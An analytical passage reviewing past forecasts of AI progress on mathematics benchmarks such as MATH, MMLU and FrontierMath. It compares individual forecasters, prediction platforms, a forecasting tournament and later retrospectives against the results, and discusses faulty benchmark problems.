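He also allowed for the chance that a year would bring no new results on MATH. He counted six leading language models since the start of 2019, or about 1.7 a year. If such models arrive at random at that rate, the chance of a year without one is e^−1.7, or 18%. For papers on mathematics he guessed a rate of 1.1 a year, which gives 33%. If the two were independent, the chance of neither would be 6%. He raised this to 12% because he thought the two were probably correlated and the developers of a new model might not test it on MATH.

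After moving his numbers slightly towards those on Metaculus, he gave an 80% chance that the score would be between 55% and 90%. The result was at the 41st percentile of his forecast. A range that wide is likely to include the result, so one success is weak evidence of skill, but the 2021 group's range had been far too narrow.

### Which improvements happened

The 2023 record came from OpenAI researchers who fine-tuned GPT-4. The next table sets Steinhardt's list against what they did.

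| Improvement | Gain he expected, in points | By June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Better selection than majority voting | 8, at most 25 | Added about 10, but the training data made the result ineligible |
| More mathematical training | About 5 | Apparently not: 1.5 billion tokens, against Minerva's 26 billion |
| A better-trained general model | 4 | Probably, with GPT-4 |
| Better chains of thought | 3 to 5, perhaps 10 | Yes, through training |
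| A larger model | About 2 | Probably, with GPT-4 |

Steinhardt had been thinking of better prompts when he wrote down chains of thought. The OpenAI team instead had GPT-4 write solutions to the training problems, kept those that reached the right answer and fine-tuned the model on them. The team did this only to get solutions in a consistent format, with one step per line. But another team had used a similar procedure to raise a model's GSM8K score from 74% to 82%, so Steinhardt suspected that the fine-tuning explained much of the gain.

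He found two mistakes in his reasoning. He had forgotten that larger models usually train on more text, which helps separately from size. He had also assumed that a new record-setting model would have all of Minerva's advantages, but GPT-4 had far less mathematical fine-tuning. This comparison is partly guesswork, because OpenAI has published little about how it trained GPT-4, and the model may have trained on a great deal of mathematics before fine-tuning.

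In 2022 Steinhardt doubted that researchers could easily build a good verifier for problems as varied as those in MATH, but the OpenAI team built one within a year. If the rules had allowed it, the record would have been about 80%, roughly the 70th percentile of his forecast. GPT-4 reached 84.3% in August 2023 by running code, which would have been at about his 80th percentile if it had counted. His forecast holds up under any of these readings of the rules because he gave some probability to improvements he didn't think likely.

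### Extrapolating over time and over size

Steinhardt's 2.9 points a month and the MATH paper's 1.3 points per tenfold increase in parameters are both slopes of straight lines through MATH scores. To extend the line for model size, a forecaster has to assume that developers change only the number of parameters. The line for time averages the gains from everything developers did in those months, including all the methods behind Minerva. To extend that line, a forecaster has to assume that people will keep finding improvements that add about as many points in total, but doesn't have to know what those improvements will be.

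Extrapolating over model size and extrapolating over time would have given very different impressions in July 2022, even with Minerva's much steeper slope. A line over size through the majority-vote scores of Minerva's smallest and largest versions reaches 69.6% at about 13 trillion parameters, while a line through the two largest reaches it at more than 200 trillion. OpenAI never disclosed GPT-4's size, so outsiders can't tell how wrong those figures are. They give no date, but a reader could easily have taken them to mean that 70% was many years away. The line over time put the same score less than seven months away, or about eleven months with Steinhardt's slowdown.

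The worst weakness of forecasting from a trend over time is that it requires a history of results. The MATH record did not change before Minerva appeared, so a trend line drawn until then would have been flat. Steinhardt could calculate a rate of 2.9 points a month only because Minerva's surprising result was already known. A forecaster in 2021 would have had to use a rate from other benchmarks. The LAMBADA record that Owain Evans later pointed to rose by about 3.5 points a month, which would have put MATH at 59% by June 2022, but he chose that example with hindsight.

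The line also can't continue past 100%. If scores on MATH had kept rising by 2.9 points a month, they would have reached that limit in December 2023. A forecaster therefore has to judge how progress will slow, and can't work that out from the line alone.

### Metaculus and Hypermind

Two crowds answered the same question in the summer of 2022.

| Forecast of the June 2023 MATH record | Median | Error in points |
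|---|---|---|
| Hypermind contest, 2021 | 21% | −48.6 |
| Hypermind, mid-July 2022 | 64.1% | −5.5 |
| Steinhardt, July 2022 | 73% | +3.4 |
| Metaculus, July 2022 | 74% | +4.4 |

All three new forecasts were close, with errors both above and below the results. Steinhardt judged Hypermind's forecast for MATH better than his own or Metaculus's, because its distribution was narrower and still included the result.

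Hypermind did much worse on MMLU, with a median forecast of 72.5% in July. Steinhardt had publicly pointed out that this was too low even without any new inventions. Minerva scored 75.0% on the science and mathematics subjects, which make up a third of MMLU, compared with Chinchilla's 54.9%. Replacing Chinchilla's answers with Minerva's on those subjects would have raised the record from 67.5% to 74.2%. Hypermind kept its question open until mid-August, but the result was still far outside its forecast distribution. Metaculus's forecast was similar to Steinhardt's, and the result fell at the 66th percentile of Steinhardt's.

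The Hypermind forecasters had corrected their view of MATH after a widely publicized error, but apparently not of language models in general. The platform's limited tools for shaping distributions may also have made their forecasts less accurate.

Metaculus users also made longer-range forecasts, with medians of 83% for June 2024 and 88% for June 2025. The record had reached at least 94.8% by June 2025, so their median for that date was at least 6.8 points too low, compared with at least 42.8 points for the 2021 contestants' forecast of 52%.

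### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a broader test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either superforecasters or experts in AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. The organisers rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for arguments that changed other participants' minds.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that each group had given to what happened on the AI benchmarks. (QuALITY tests whether a model understands long passages of text.)

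| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Progress on all four was faster than both groups expected. They made these forecasts during or after the summer when Minerva appeared, so one large surprise had not been enough to make either group expect the fast progress that followed.

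Across all 38 questions, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the medians didn't beat trend extrapolation. We can infer little about forecasts of mathematical ability from this, because many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on those. On MATH, predicting no change would have been a bad forecast, and extending the trend in a straight line would have predicted a score above 100%.

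### FrontierMath

By 2025, scores on MATH were so high that forecasts of them had little room for error, and attention had moved to FrontierMath. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress to the public, asked its readers to predict the best FrontierMath score at the end of the year. The median of the 421 responses was 40%, and Epoch AI reports that the best score was 40.7%.

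How bold that forecast was depends on when people made it. The record was 2% when the survey opened and 24% once OpenAI had announced its o3 model. The 24% and the year-end score also came from different tests. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, OpenAI ran its own test of o3 on what may have been a different set of 180 problems, perhaps with more computing power, while Epoch AI's tests used 290. In November 2025 Epoch AI also let models write ten times as much, because more and more of them were reaching the limit. That change may have raised the year-end score, and few respondents can have expected it.

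The same people's forecasts were less accurate on some of the other benchmarks. They predicted 62% on Cybench, a set of professional hacking exercises, and the result was 82%. Their explanations show that some relied on their impression that the exercises looked hard instead of extending the existing trend. Others expected companies to withhold high scores that might look dangerous.

Forecasts for 2026 were much further off. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored his own predictions and those of several other groups. In August 2025 he joined a forecasting panel and predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He was more optimistic than most of the panel. The record was already 40% by the end of 2025, and it reached 94% in September 2026. Some months before Todd made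 his forecast, the AI Digest respondents had predicted a higher score for 2025 than he did for 2026.

He gives two reasons for his mistakes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also mistakenly measured progress at low scores in percentage points. He now regards a rise from 2% to 4% as the same amount of progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. This is close to what an S-shaped curve implies, on which the progress that takes a model from 2% to 4% would take it from 10% to about 18.5%.

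Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress the most, and that AI experts also underestimated it, to a lesser extent. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Advances they promised within six months typically took six to 18 months.

However, scoring December forecasts in October introduces a bias. A benchmark record can't fall, so a forecast that was too low is proven wrong as soon as the record passes it, while one that was too high can't be proven wrong until the year ends. Early scoring therefore tends to find forecasts that underestimated progress and miss those that overestimated it. This bias doesn't explain the gap between a forecast of 32% and a result of 94%, but it could distort the overall tally.

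### What the faulty problems change

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI released a corrected version in June. Its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that the team ultimately corrected 123 of the 300 problems in the main set and removed 5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all models score higher on the new version and that their ranking is similar.

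The AI Digest median matched a score from the old version. If a model could never get credit for a faulty problem, only 57% of the main set could earn points, and a score of 40.7% would mean that the model solved about 71% of the sound problems. Models probably got credit for some of the faulty ones, which would make the correction smaller, so the year-end score on a sound test was probably between 41% and 71%.

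The respondents were asked to forecast the published score, and they did so almost perfectly, but partly because of the errors in the benchmark. Without those errors, their 40% forecast would have been too low, possibly by 30 points. The errors misled specialists too. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that less than 70% of FrontierMath was within reach of the models of the time, and 57% of the problems had been solved at least once. Errors in the answer key probably account for some of that apparent limit.

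Todd's forecast of 32% was too low even after allowing for the correction. The 94% score dates from after the correction, and under the same assumption it would have been about 54% on the old version. His forecast would then have been too low by 22 points instead of 62. Scores on the old version had already passed 32% a year early.

The correction also can't explain most of the progress in 2026. The clearest evidence is from Tier 4, a separate set of research-level problems. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reports that the model scored 14.6% on the old Tier 4, where 19 of the 50 problems later needed correction or removal. Even if none of those 19 could earn credit, GPT-5.2 solved at most about 24% of the other 31. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on the corrected set. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, but Anthropic's Fable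 5 had already scored 88% on Tier 4 in June.

### Forecasts that were too fast

Some forecasters have instead overestimated progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research and becoming superhuman within a few years. Eli Lifland, one of its writers, had badly underestimated progress on MATH in the 2021 contest.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's numbers with what happened and estimated that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026 they raised the estimate to about 75%, and Todd puts it at 70% to 90%. The result depends somewhat on the averaging method. When Lifland and Kokotajlo weighted every prediction equally, instead of every category, the median pace in 2025 was 84%.

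Their clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. They predicted that the record would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%. The AI Digest respondents also overshot, predicting 88% for the end of the year when the result was 80.9%. Some of them had expected fast gains because scores follow an S-shaped curve, which is steep in the middle of the range. But the curve was due to flatten, because between 5% and 10% of the benchmark's problems are probably faulty.

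Forecasts of revenue, by contrast, were too low. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario, and the AI Digest respondents underestimated the combined revenue of three leading companies by almost half. Forecasters who expect fast progress can evidently overestimate one measure and underestimate another in the same year. None of these errors concerns mathematics, where it is hard to find a forecast from 2025 that was much too high.

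### Whether experts did better than generalists

In the persuasion tournament, domain experts gave the four AI outcomes two to four times as much probability as superforecasters did. The first round of forecasts was in about July 2022, just after Minerva's release. Superforecasters' first forecasts for MATH in 2024 had a 95th percentile of 55%, less than 5 points above Minerva's score. Steinhardt concluded that the superforecasters had missed Minerva's result, perhaps because they ran out of time, and thought the experts might have looked better on MATH simply because they knew about that result.

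By the final round in October, at least one participant was citing the 2021 contest as a warning, and the superforecasters had raised their numbers, though these were still lower than the experts'. In August 2023 Steinhardt used Metaculus's newer forecast to check both groups' forecasts. Metaculus gave a 25% chance that the 2024 MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 15% chance that it would exceed the experts'. If the two groups' forecasts had been well calibrated, both chances should have been about 5%. Knowing about Minerva therefore explains some of the gap, but probably not all of it, and the experts were overconfident too.

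Another explanation is that people who work on a technology may just expect more of it, which helps when progress is fast. On two climate questions, experts were again more optimistic about technology than superforecasters, and this time it made them less accurate. Experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters predicted $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the real figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no difference in accuracy between the two groups.

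Self-selection makes the other comparisons harder to interpret. Steinhardt had thought in 2022 that experts were more pessimistic than the paid forecasters, but he changed his mind a year later. He noted that his earlier impression came from hallway conversations, while the tournament's experts had made careful numerical predictions with some money at stake. He also noted that experts who volunteer a forecast are more likely to be right. The AI Digest respondents were also self-selected. Nearly three quarters reported professional or academic experience with AI, mostly of five years or less, and half expected machines to surpass human workers at every task by 2030. But respondents who expected this to happen later were about as accurate on the benchmarks as those who expected it sooner.

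Experts who don't select themselves in this way have done far worse. A December 2024 survey asked more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to such a problem in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a famous problem by the end of 2027, because he expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea.
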